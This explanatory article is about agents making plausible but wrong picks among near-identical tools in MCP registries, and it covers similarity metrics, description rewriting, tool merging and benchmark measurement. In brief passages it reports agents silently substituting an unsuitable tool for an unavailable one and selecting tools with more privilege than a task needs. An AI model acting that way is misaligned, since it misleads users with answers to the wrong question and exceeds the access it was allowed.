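# Plausible but wrong substitutions among near-identical tools in agent registries

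## Tools, registries and the kind of error in question

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up a statistic, query a database or send an email, it needs a program that runs code at its request. The model and program together make up an agent, and the functions the agent can call are its tools. The model normally receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters (the function's inputs), but not the code. It has to work out from these which tool suits the task.

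An agent sometimes picks a tool that closely resembles the right one. The call succeeds and returns a plausible result, and the agent carries on with an answer to the wrong question. Such a call is a wrong substitution. It is harder to notice than most software failures because it produces no error message, and the opportunities for it grow as agents draw on large collections of tools from independent developers.

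### How an agent calls a tool

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), a study of agents whose tools return nothing usable, writes the basic step in a compact form. The model $M$ starts with the user's question $q$, a system prompt $s$ (the developer's standing instructions) and a set of tools $T$. From these it selects a tool $\tau$ and writes a call $c$, which consists of the tool's name and the arguments, i.e. the values for its parameters:

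$(\tau, c) = M(q, s, T)$

Running the call gives a result $z = \tau(c)$. The model then writes its response from the question, the instructions, the call and the result: $y = M(q, s, c, z)$.

Nearly all of this is text. The program puts the tool definitions into the model's context, which is everything the model can read at that step. The model writes the call as a short structured string. The program recognises the string, runs the function and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A longer task repeats this loop many times, so a number from the second round can easily become an input to the ninth.

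In the simplest arrangement, the model receives every tool definition before the request. Krikorian, Li and Corso (2026) report in *NTILC* that the average definition in their test data is about 120 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), so definitions for 5,000 tools would take up some 600,000 tokens. Developers of large deployments therefore often show the model only some of its tools at a time. The full set of tools an agent could use is its catalog, and the tools shown to the model at one step are the visible set.

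### The Model Context Protocol and its registries

Most agents now get at least some of their tools from outside through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that developers downloaded the protocol's software kits more than 700 million times in the 30 days to November 23, 2026.

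Under MCP, developers offer tools through a server. The client, which is the agent's side of the connection, asks the server for its tool definitions and calls a tool by sending its name and arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, requires each definition to include a name and an input schema (a machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool takes and their types). An output schema is optional. The specification recommends, but does not require, that names be unique within a server. Two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, and the specification leaves it to the client to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.

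A registry is a published collection of tools, or of servers offering tools, from which people can equip their agents. The Model Context Protocol project opened an official registry in September 2025, describing it as "an open catalog and API for publicly available MCP servers" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Each record describes a server and gives its location. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded all 72,606 version records in August 2026 and found no tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them. To learn which tools a server offers, and how closely they resemble those on another server, one has to connect to it or read its source code.

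The latest figure for the size of the official registry is 78,140 listings on December 5, 2026, from *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a page on the market-tracking site AgentMarketIndex. This figure deserves some caution because it is much higher than earlier counts would suggest. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 16,548 unique servers on July 14 and 24,135 on August 22, or about 195 new ones a day. At that pace, the registry would have reached roughly 45,000 by early December. Either growth sped up a great deal or the site counts differently (it removes duplicates, but it also adds a handful of entries from another source).

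A listed server may also not work. Afsar randomly sampled 400 listed servers that run on the user's own machine as packages from npm, a large public software library, and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords. Only 195 responded properly. The median server among those offered 8 tools, and the largest offered 300. An agent connected to ten servers of median size would have about 80 tools.

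Counts that go beyond the official registry exceed a million tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) gathered server addresses in November 2026 from 41 directories and several other public traces. They contacted 332,130 of these addresses and found 98,542 open servers with at least one tool, for a total of 1,179,788 tools. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of 110,482 projects. The two sets of tools overlap to an unknown extent, so the figures can't be added together.

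### An example: two measures of inflation

The following example is invented, figures included. A registry lists a server of economic statistics, and the server offers three tools:

```
get_cpi_index(month)
    Returns the consumer price index for the given month.

get_cpi_change_12m(month)
    Returns the percentage change in consumer prices
    over the 12 months to the given month.

get_core_cpi_change_12m(month)
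    Returns the percentage change in core consumer prices
    over the 12 months to the given month.
```

A user asks whether wages kept up with consumer prices over the past year. The agent needs the rate at which consumer prices rose, and it makes this call:

```
{ "name": "get_core_cpi_change_12m",
  "arguments": { "month": "2026-10" } }
```

The result is 3.6%. Core inflation leaves out food and energy, whose prices swing more than most. It is a useful statistic, but people also buy food and energy with their wages, so the user's question concerns the headline rate. `get_cpi_change_12m` would have returned that rate, which is 4.4%. If wages grew by an amount between those two figures, the agent will wrongly tell the user that they kept up with inflation.

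The checks that might have stopped this error all pass. The server offers a tool with that name, so the call doesn't produce an unknown-tool error. The agent supplied a month in the format the input schema requires, and the function ran without a fault. If the server declares an output schema, the client can test the result against it, but both tools return a percentage in the same form. A range check that accepts any inflation rate from −2% to 15% would accept both numbers, and a developer could not set a range narrow enough to reject 3.6% but accept 4.4% without already knowing the answer.

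The notation in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* helps explain why. The paper defines the validity of a result relative to the question, as $V_q(z)$, which equals 1 when $z$ contains valid and usable data for $q$ and 0 when it does not. The failures in that study include timeouts, server errors, and results that arrive with an apparently normal status but are empty, cut short or corrupted, so the fault is visible in $z$. The core inflation figure has no such fault, and is invalid only because it does not answer $q$. A check therefore has to compare the result, or the call that produced it, with what the user wanted, and the only visible clue is the word "core" in the agent's call.

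The core and headline inflation tools also take the same argument, so checking the inputs would not reveal that an agent had picked the wrong one. By contrast, Krikorian and colleagues use the term "semantic blur" for tools with nearly identical descriptions but incompatible arguments, such as one weather function that takes a zip code and another that takes a latitude and longitude. An agent that has only a zip code and picks the coordinate version must find the coordinates, make them up or leave them out. If it leaves them out, a server that checks its inputs will reject the call. Krikorian and colleagues score the compatibility of two tools by the share of their signature (argument names and types, return type and so on) that they have in common. The core and headline tools would score at or near 1, just like two tools that really are interchangeable.

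### What counts as a wrong substitution

A wrong substitution, then, is a call to a tool that resembles the right one, where

1. the tool exists,
2. the call is valid,
3. the result is believable, and
4. the result answers a different question from the one the user asked.

The third condition excludes some wrong calls even within the example. Suppose the agent had called `get_cpi_index`, received 339.3 and read it as the yearly percentage rise in prices. That rate would be absurd in most countries in most years, and a crude range check would flag it. The core figure is more dangerous because it is nearly right.

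The definition also covers cases where the right tool was unavailable. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, lists silently replacing an unavailable tool with an unsuitable one as a failure. This is a wrong substitution if the replacement returns a believable result. Tools made to deceive, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in their descriptions, are a separate security problem.

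Several similar failures fall outside the definition. The easiest to distinguish is a call to an invented tool. If the model calls `get_inflation_rate`, which no server in the example offers, the server returns an "Unknown tool" error, so the call doesn't meet the first condition. The agent may recover badly, but it has information that something went wrong.

A call that ends in an error also does not qualify, even when the agent picked the wrong tool. If the agent had asked the core tool for a month that the statistics office had not yet published, a well-built server would have returned a message saying so, flagged as an error. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should pass such messages to the model so that it can correct itself. An experiment that counts wrong picks without checking what the tools returned will mix mistakes that produce errors with silent ones.

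Calling the right tool with wrong arguments is harder to classify. If the agent calls `get_cpi_change_12m` but asks for October 2025, it gets a believable answer to a different question, and read literally, all four conditions hold. The case is excluded because the agent did not substitute one tool for another. This boundary depends on how the developer divided up the functions. If a single tool, `get_inflation(month, measure)`, accepted "headline" and "core" as values of `measure`, choosing the wrong measure would be a wrong argument instead of a wrong tool. Any count of wrong substitutions therefore partly reflects how developers write tools.

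An agent can also choose the right tool and get a wrong result because the tool is faulty. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, describe an agent that queries a catalog for the number of samples that meet two conditions. The documentation gives a slightly wrong name for one filter, so the service ignores that filter and returns a normal success code with a count that is far too high. Of the 15 public research services they tested, 11 responded this way to at least one plausible mistake, with counts up to 691 times too large. This is a silent failure, meaning that the call appears to succeed and neither the agent nor the user is alerted to the error. A wrong substitution is also a silent failure, but its cause and remedies are different.

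More queries to the same service can reveal that it ignores a filter. The number of samples that meet conditions A and B, plus the number that meet A but not B, must equal the number that meet A. A service that ignores B breaks this rule. Dip and colleagues build their checks on identities like this one. The core inflation tool would pass any such test because it works as its developer intended.

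Finally, choosing between equivalent tools is not an error, because either would answer the request equally well. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools on different servers that all send an email through Gmail, with names such as `send_gmail_message` and `gmail_send`. They also treat `execute_sql`, `run_sql` and `execute_query` as interchangeable where each runs the user's query against a database. However, equivalence depends on the request and the setup. For example, two SQL tools connected to different databases are not equivalent for a question about last month's orders.

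It can also hold between tools that look less alike than the two inflation rates. An agent could call `get_cpi_index` twice, get 325.0 for October 2025 and 339.3 for October 2026, and divide the second by the first to get the correct 4.4% increase. A test that accepted only `get_cpi_change_12m` would mark that agent wrong.

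## How alike tool descriptions are, and what rewriting or merging them does

The descriptions of the headline and core inflation tools differ by one word, and an agent that confuses them gets no warning. Researchers measure similarity in different ways, so their published figures for how common such pairs are in real registries look contradictory. A developer who finds a confusable pair can rewrite the descriptions or merge the tools. Rewriting has raised scores in experiments, though it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from better choices between similar tools. Merging is safe only when the tools are interchangeable.

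### Scoring resemblance by words and by meaning

The older way to compare two descriptions is to count the words they share. Each description becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the whole collection. In the common version, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), the number for word $w$ in description $d$ is

$\text{weight}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \times \log(N / n_w)$

where $\text{tf}(w, d)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $d$, $N$ is the number of descriptions and $n_w$ is the number of descriptions that contain $w$. A word like "returns", which appears in a great many tool descriptions, gets a low weight, and a rare word gets a high one. The score for two descriptions with lists $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity:

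$\cos(a, b) = \dfrac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when the descriptions have no words in common.

The inflation tools show what such a score can miss. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores here use word counts without the rarity weights. The core tool's description contains every word of the headline tool's description plus "core", and scores 0.98 against it. The index tool's description scores only 0.66, yet an agent can work out the headline rate from the index tool and not from the core tool. If another server described a tool as "Gives the headline inflation rate, year on year", that tool would answer the same question as the headline tool but score only 0.21, all of it due to the word "the".

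Putting the rarity weights back helps less than one might hope. If $S$ is the sum of the squared weights of the shared words and $c$ is the weight of "core", the score for the headline and core descriptions is $\sqrt{S/(S + c^2)}$. It drops below 0.70 only if $c^2$ exceeds about $1.04\,S$, which means "core" alone must have more squared weight than all the shared words combined.

Embeddings deal with the paraphrase problem. A neural network trained on large amounts of text turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and the cosine again measures how similar two lists are. "Headline inflation rate, year on year" should now score as similar to "percentage change in consumer prices over the 12 months". But core inflation is also close in meaning to headline inflation, so the wrong tool scores high too. Scores from different methods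 or embedding models are not on a common scale, so a threshold of 0.8 in one study may be stricter or looser than 0.7 in another.

A more basic problem is that both measures compare text, but whether two tools answer the same question depends on their code, the data behind them and the request. Two SQL tools with identical descriptions score a perfect 1 even if they query different databases.

### How alike the tools in a registry are

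The best evidence on the official MCP registry is Afsar's random sample from August 2026, in which the 195 working servers advertised 2,766 tools. Afsar joined each tool's name to its description, removed exact repeats, and compared the remaining 2,756 texts using TF-IDF on single words and two-word phrases. Afsar counted a tool as a near-duplicate if it scored 0.70 or more against at least one other tool.

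Only about 77 of the tools (2.8%) met this test. The share fell to 1.1% at a threshold of 0.80 and to 0.0% at 0.90. All the near-duplicate pairs Afsar found, at any threshold, were between tools on the same server.

Afsar then applied the same method to two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL v4 (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) and the English part of UltraTool. Here, each test task has its own list of tools and is treated as the equivalent of a server.

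| Collection | Tools after removing exact repeats | Tools with a near-duplicate (0.70) | Tools with a near-duplicate on another server or in another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry draw | 2,756 | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 2,724 | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool | 2,032 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

BFCL has six times the registry's rate of near-duplicates, but nearly all of them have their partners in other tasks, so a model taking the test rarely has to choose between the two. The contrast in the last column is partly due to the number of tools in each task or server. BFCL has 1.8 distinct tools per task and the registry draw has 14.2 per server, so leaving out pairs within the same task or server removes far fewer pairs from BFCL. UltraTool has fewer near-duplicates than the registry, so the BFCL result does not extend to benchmarks in general.

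The sample behind the registry figure covered only npm packages that run on the user's machine, a type that made up 30.7% of the registry at the time. Afsar points out that the method counts words, so it treats two tools that do the same thing as distinct if their descriptions use different words.

This second limit matters a great deal because tool descriptions are short. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, found that the median description of MCP tools listed on public marketplaces was 10 tokens long. If two ten-word descriptions share six words and all words count equally, they score 0.60, which is below Afsar's lowest threshold. Two developers who describe the same function independently could easily share fewer than six. A word count can miss overlap like that among the 18 Gmail tools that Tang and colleagues found on different servers.

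The 2.8% figure also doesn't measure the share of tools at risk of a wrong substitution. According to Afsar, the near-duplicates belong to the families that a single project naturally produces, such as `list_x`, `get_x` and `create_x`. An agent that creates a record instead of fetching one may have made a serious mistake, but the result will probably look different from what it expected. Confusing two inflation measures is harder to notice afterwards, and a word count doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of pair.

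### Equal functions and cloned code

Two other studies found much more overlap, and neither contradicts Afsar. The first is Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ETOM*, who were building a benchmark and needed to know which tools could stand in for one another, so as not to mark a correct choice wrong. Their collection has 2,375 tools on 491 servers, taken from the registry run by the company Glama. They grouped the tools in several steps:

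1. For each tool, they used an embedding model to retrieve up to ten others with a similarity above 0.8.
2. A language model judged each pair and decided whether the two tools were functionally equivalent.
3. An algorithm joined the approved pairs into groups, so that any tools connected by a chain of approved pairs ended up together. This gave 145 candidate groups.
4. For each test request, a search retrieved the ten most relevant tools, and GPT-4.1 selected those that could fulfil it.
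5. People compared these selections with the candidate groups and examined the borderline cases.

95 groups survived, which the benchmark calls "equal function sets". An agent scores a point for choosing any member of the right set.

The later steps caught mistakes that were not visible in the descriptions. One candidate group contained the `list_note` tools of Notion and HackMD, two note-taking applications. The two tools' descriptions are nearly the same, but a user who asks for their HackMD documents has no use for a list of Notion notes. The reviewers removed the Notion tool and grouped HackMD's `list_note` with HackMD's `list_document`. An agent that substituted Notion's tool for HackMD's would get a well-formed list of real documents from the wrong application.

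The choice of servers probably also contributed to the overlap. Dong and colleagues started from the top 50 servers in each of Glama's categories, where several developers have likely covered the same popular services. A random sample would include far fewer servers for the same service.

Kim and colleagues compared source code instead of descriptions. They collected 7,508 MCP repositories (a repository is the folder of code behind one or more servers) with 87,564 tools, and left out pairs by the same developer. One measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct code words that two repositories share divided by the number that occur in either. On this measure, 758 pairs, involving 441 repositories, scored 80% or more. The researchers inspected 20 of these pairs by hand and judged 12 to be clones. The other measure, based on long stretches of preserved code, flagged 517 pairs, and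 the researchers judged 17 of the 20 they inspected to be clones.

A very rough estimate suggests that Afsar's draw of 195 servers should contain around 20 cloned pairs. The draw forms 18,915 pairs, while Kim and colleagues compared about 29 million. If the same proportion of pairs scored above 80%, the expected number in the draw is about 0.5, so finding none would be no surprise. But Kim and colleagues also found clones at lower scores. Five of the 20 pairs they sampled with a similarity of 40–60% were clones, and 107,481 pairs fell in that range. The estimate of 20 comes from scaling up their samples, so it rests mostly on those five clones and on the two collections being alike.

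If this is even roughly right, cloned code often comes with different descriptions. Some developers may copy a server and rewrite its text, a possibility that Afsar explicitly leaves open. Others may copy the code and connect it to another service. Kim and colleagues counted two repositories as clones if they shared substantial logic for, say, logging in to a service or handling its responses. Two repositories can share all of this while one reports the weather and the other reports share prices. Whether two tools share code is therefore poor evidence of whether they can be used to answer the same question.

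So a registry can have few near-identical descriptions across authors, yet many interchangeable tools and a good deal of copied code. Someone assembling an agent is most likely to find the closest wording within one server. Across servers, the harder problem is telling which differently worded tools do the same thing. Names are little help. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of 10,831 MCP servers, reports 73% repeated tool names.

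### What is wrong with existing descriptions

Similar tools would cause less trouble if their descriptions made the differences clear, but most apparently don't. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 856 tools on 103 servers. Three language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B-A3B) scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points: the tool's purpose, when and how to use it, its limitations, its parameters, examples, and whether the description was long and complete enough. An average score below 3 on any point counted as a "smell", programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality.

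At least one flaw appeared in 97.1% of the descriptions. This figure overstates the problem, because a description could fail merely for lacking a good example, and Hasan and colleagues later found that removing examples did not measurably reduce performance. The rates for individual flaws are more informative. Of the descriptions, 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear, 89.3% lacked adequate guidance on when and how to use it, and 89.8% did not adequately state its limitations. PayPal's official `create_invoice` tool, for instance, had the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers did not do better than community ones by a statistically significant margin.

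The models judged each description by itself, so they did not assess what matters most for wrong substitutions, which is whether the description distinguishes the tool from similar ones. A clear and complete description can still fail to do this, and a terse one may be adequate if nothing else on the server resembles the tool.

Hasan and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 mini write fuller descriptions, using logs of real calls to supply examples and limitations. They tested the result on MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 231 tasks in six domains. Overall success rose for all four models they tried:

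| Model | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. All four models are well behind those in use in December 2026, and newer models may depend less on the description.

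The "before" figures for the first three models come from the benchmark's original publication, so something other than the descriptions may have changed between the two runs. In the web-search domain, for example, Hasan and colleagues used a different search server. Only Qwen3-Next-80B ran with both sets of descriptions in the same study, so its gain of 5.6 points is the most trustworthy. It received a shortened version of the new text and was also the only model that needed fewer steps.

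The study also reports that fuller descriptions made performance worse in 16.67% of cases, or 4 of the 24 combinations of model and domain. Judging by the percentages and the size of each domain, three of those declines amount to a single task each. In the other, GLM-4.5 completed five fewer of the 55 web search tasks. Fuller descriptions do add steps, but there is little evidence that they harm performance.

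The benchmark scores whole tasks, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from better choices between similar tools. Passing better arguments to the tools could account for a good part of it. Hasan and colleagues give the example of a share-price tool whose description mentioned a start and an end date without naming the parameters or their format. Agents asked about a single month would choose the right tool but request several years of prices.

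A rise in how often agents choose a tool is even weaker evidence of better choices. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, agents chose servers whose descriptions met the study's standard over functionally equivalent ones 72% of the time, compared with a baseline of 20%. This helps the server's developer, but the user would have got an equally good answer either way. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits can drastically increase a tool's use over its alternatives, so a description can also lead agents to choose the wrong tool.

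### Rewriting descriptions to separate similar tools

*JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) aimed more directly at confusion between tools. An agent attempts a small batch of requests whose correct calls are known. A second model, o3-mini, receives the errors and proposes changes to the agent's general instructions and to the descriptions of the tools involved. If the new text scores better on the batch, the system tests it on a separate set of requests, and it keeps the version that does best there.

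They tested this on ToolACE, a tool-calling benchmark, using 121 test requests and catalogs of roughly 500 and 1,000 tools. For comparison, they ran GEPA, an existing method that rewrites only the general instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct tool selections.

| Model | Tools | Original text | Instructions rewritten (GEPA) | Instructions and descriptions rewritten (JTPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
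| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 63.8 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,000 | 61.1 | 73.4 | 75.1 |
| o3-mini | 500 | 70.8 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| o3-mini | 1,000 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 | 500 | 73.0 | 77.2 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1,000 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 78.7 |

JTPRO improved on the original text by 5 to 14 points, but GEPA, which leaves the descriptions unchanged, achieved much of the same gain. JTPRO's lead over GEPA, 1.4 to 5.1 points, better indicates how much rewriting the descriptions added. That lead was largest for GPT-5, the strongest of the three models. The share of requests with both the right tool and the right arguments also rose, from 62.7% to 74.4% for GPT-5 with 500 tools.

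These scores come from comparing each call with an answer key. Nobody ran the tools, so the experiment can't show how many wrong picks would have returned a believable result.

Ghoshal and colleagues also checked whether rewriting made the descriptions less alike. They grouped tools whose names shared a prefix, such as `get_ip_` or `get_page_`, which gave 37 groups covering 109 of the 500 tools. They then used embeddings to measure the similarity within each group. Only 6 groups became less alike. The largest drop was from 0.668 to 0.502, for a pair of tools that look up IP addresses, and the average drop across all groups was 0.012.

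This is less surprising given what the edits contained. The system changed 55 of the 500 descriptions, and in 28 of those 55 it added advice on the format of an argument, the most common addition. Nine descriptions gained a statement that the tool was preferred for some purpose, five a warning about what it was not for, and three a reference to another tool. The original description of a tool called `search` was "Perform Google search and get results." The new one listed the tool's search filters and directed general queries to `web_search`.

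Some of these rules may not reflect any real difference between the tools. The system learns from an answer key, and if the key favours one of two equivalent tools, a rule to prefer that tool raises the score without improving any answer. A preference is worth adding to a description when a developer can say what would go wrong if the agent ignored it.

For the inflation tools, that is easy to say. A rewrite might look like this:

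```
get_cpi_change_12m(month)
    Returns the percentage change in consumer prices, including
    food and energy, over the 12 months to the given month.
    Use for the cost of living, for real wages, and whenever the
    user asks about "inflation" without naming a measure.
```

get_core_cpi_change_12m(month)
    Returns the percentage change in consumer prices, excluding
    food and energy, over the 12 months to the given month.
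    Use only if the user asks for core or underlying inflation.
    For wages or the cost of living, use get_cpi_change_12m.
```

The original description of the core tool was accurate, but the word "core" only helps a model that connects it with food and energy, and then connects food and energy with the purpose of the user's question. The new description explains how the tool's output differs and relates that difference to things users ask about, such as wages. The headline tool's description also had to change, because the original did not indicate that another measure existed.

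The first sentences of the two new descriptions still have a similarity score of 0.96 by a plain word count, compared with 0.98 for the originals. A sentence that explains how one tool differs from another often repeats most of the words in the other tool's sentence, because the tools are similar. Developers could lower the similarity score by varying the wording at random, but this would not help the agent.

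Cross-references like the one in the last line only work if the author knows which other tools the agent has. A server's developer knows the other tools on that server, and Afsar found all the near-identical wording within single servers. But the developer can't know what else a user will install, so distinguishing tools on different servers is a job for whoever assembles the agent. This is technically feasible, since Hasan and colleagues replaced descriptions on the client's side without changing any server's code.

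### Merging overlapping tools

Merging near-identical tools removes the choice between them. An agent needs only one of the 18 Gmail tools, and every definition removed frees space in the model's context. The grouping procedure of Dong and colleagues provides most of the steps. It finds similar descriptions, has a model judge each pair, joins the approved pairs into groups, and checks the groups against real requests. They stop there because they use the groups only to decide which answers their benchmark should accept. A developer who wants a smaller catalog must also keep one tool from each group or write a new definition for the whole group, and in either case make sure that calls to it reach a working function with the right arguments.

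A wrong merge is worse than an unclear description. A careful model might still pick the right one of two poorly described inflation tools. But if the developer has merged them and kept only the core inflation tool, the agent cannot get the 12-month headline rate directly, and nothing in the tools it sees indicates that one is missing. The error would then occur on every request for the headline rate, whichever model the agent uses.

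The joining step is especially suspect because it treats equivalence as transitive. Suppose a second server offers `inflation_yoy` with the description "Returns annual inflation." A model could reasonably call it equivalent to the headline tool, and might also call it equivalent to the core tool, because the description is too vague to rule out either. The algorithm would then put all three tools in one group, even though the model never judged the headline and core tools equivalent. A safer rule would require every pair in a group to pass, and would leave out vaguely described tools until someone had found out what they return.

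Even a correct judgment about whether two functions do the same job may not hold for every request. The `list_note` tools of Notion and HackMD do the same job in different places, so merging them is harmless only if the new tool keeps the place as an input. Combining the two inflation tools into a single `get_inflation(month, measure)` likewise loses no information, but the model still has to choose a measure. If the developer makes `measure` optional with "core" as the default, an agent that leaves it out when the request needs the other measure will get the wrong figure, and the call won't show that a choice was made.

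Ghoshal and colleagues decided against merging tools because companies that already run them usually can't change the tools' names or interfaces. The researchers edited only the descriptions, which leaves every tool available and is easy to undo.

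## How wrong picks are measured and how often they occur

Merging similar tools is often unsafe or impractical, so many agents will have to choose between them. Published rates of wrong picks when the agent can see the right tool range from about 1% to nearly 60%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as a wrong pick and what they divided the count by. In the most direct experiment, researchers added look-alikes to an agent's tools. Six commercial models chose the kinds of look-alike most likely to cause a wrong substitution in about 1% to 3% of the tasks that included them. Nobody appears to have published a rate for ordinary use.

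### What to divide by

In an invented example, an agent handles ten tasks. In four of them, the tools it can see include a look-alike of the right one, such as the core inflation tool when the question is about the headline rate.

| Task | Look-alike visible? | Calls | Calls to the look-alike | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 1 | Wrong |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 1 | Right, after the agent corrected itself |
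| 3 | Yes | 4 | 0 | Right |
| 4 | Yes | 4 | 0 | Wrong, because of an arithmetic slip |
| 5–10 | No | 30 in total | 0 | Two wrong, for other reasons |

The same two mistakes give at least five different rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picks per call | 2 / 50 | 4% |
| Average share of wrong calls within a task | (1/2 + 1/10) / 10 | 6% |
| Tasks with at least one wrong pick | 2 / 10 | 20% |
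| Tasks with at least one wrong pick, among those that offered a look-alike | 2 / 4 | 50% |
| Failed tasks that failed because of a wrong pick | 1 / 4 | 25% |

The per-call rate is one minus a common accuracy measure. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of how agents work and how to evaluate them, defines that accuracy as the share of all steps at which the agent chose the correct tool. If the agent chose correctly at $m_i$ of the $s_i$ steps in task $i$, its accuracy over $N$ tasks is

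$\text{accuracy} = \dfrac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_N}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}$

Long tasks dominate this measure because they contain more steps. Averaging within each task first gives every task equal weight, so the mistake in task 1 counts five times as much as the one in task 2.

Other studies record only whether a run contains a mistake. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of tool calls, counts a tool selection error if at least one call goes to an irrelevant tool or the agent fails to use a suitable one. Such a rate rises with the length of the task. If an agent errs independently on 2% of its calls, it will err at least once in 18% of ten-call tasks.

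A developer whose catalog contains near-identical tools mainly needs the rate of wrong picks among tasks that offered a look-alike, since the agent can't make the mistake on other tasks. The share of failures caused by wrong picks is the hardest to interpret. If the agent in the example stopped making all other errors, that share would rise from 25% to 100% even though it still chose tools the same way.

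A model can also make few wrong picks because it calls few tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) examines agents that choose tools with more access than a task requires. In that study, DeepSeek-v3.2 ended 32.7% of scenarios without calling any tool.

### Which picks count as wrong

A test that accepts a single gold tool at each step counts some good choices as errors. If three tools are equivalent and the test accepts only one of them, an agent that picks among the three at random will score 33% on average without making a mistake. The equal function sets of Dong and colleagues avoid this problem, but someone has to build and check the sets.

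Scoring only the final answer also avoids it, but can miss real errors. If wages in the inflation example grew by 5%, they would outpace both the headline rate of 4.4% and the core rate of 3.6%, so an agent that called the core tool would reach the right conclusion from the wrong figure.

A wrong figure can pass even when it appears in the answer. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers. A language model checks each final answer against a list of factual claims, 4.7 on average, and gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points. The task passes if the average score is at least 0.75. The model's instructions allow a percentage to differ from the expected value by up to one percentage point. The two inflation rates differ by 0.8 points, so a model that followed this rule would accept core inflation as headline inflation. An answer can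 also get one claim in five completely wrong and still pass.

Automatic graders make plainer mistakes too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the full records of 496 benchmark runs and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. They disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%).

| Benchmark | How it grades | Model tested | Runs reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
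|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Final database state and statements in the answer | Kimi K2.6 | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks claims | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and state of a simulator | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | A model judges against criteria it has generated | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 30.5% |

In one task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader searched the answer for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making the returns. The run passed because the grader required an unchanged database.

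These disagreements are about whether the task succeeded, so the 18.5% can't be used to correct a rate of wrong tool choices. The direction of the errors also matters, but Vaghasiya and colleagues report it only for τ²-Bench, where the grader wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three.

Across 23 runs of LiveMCPBench with the same model and settings, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If each of the 95 tasks succeeded independently at the average rate of 69.4%, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. The scores varied at least that much, partly because the agent behaved differently each time and partly because the judge used new criteria. A difference of a few points between two models on a single run therefore means very little.

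The same team built a grader that first checks facts about the final state, such as whether a file exists, and uses a model only to judge qualities like clarity. It agreed with experts on 95.5% of 420 runs and was too strict in all 19 disagreements. This approach suits tasks that change something, but a task that only looks up a number leaves no change to check. Wrong substitutions are hardest to notice in these lookup tasks.

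Identifying why an agent failed is harder than detecting that it failed. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), the automatic scorer matched human annotators on task success in 89.5% of cases but on the main error in only 81.4%. Misdiagnosed failures are therefore an added source of error in any rate of wrong tool choices based on automatic diagnosis.

### Wrong tools in MCP-Atlas

MCP-Atlas is one of several benchmarks that place distractors beside the right tools. Each task shows the agent between 6 and 37 tools. The agent needs 4.1 of these on average, and the other 11.1 are distractors from similar categories. The distractors vary in how close they are to the right tool. In a task that requires querying a Notion database, they include three other Notion functions, but also tools for reading Slack messages and looking up the owners of web domains.

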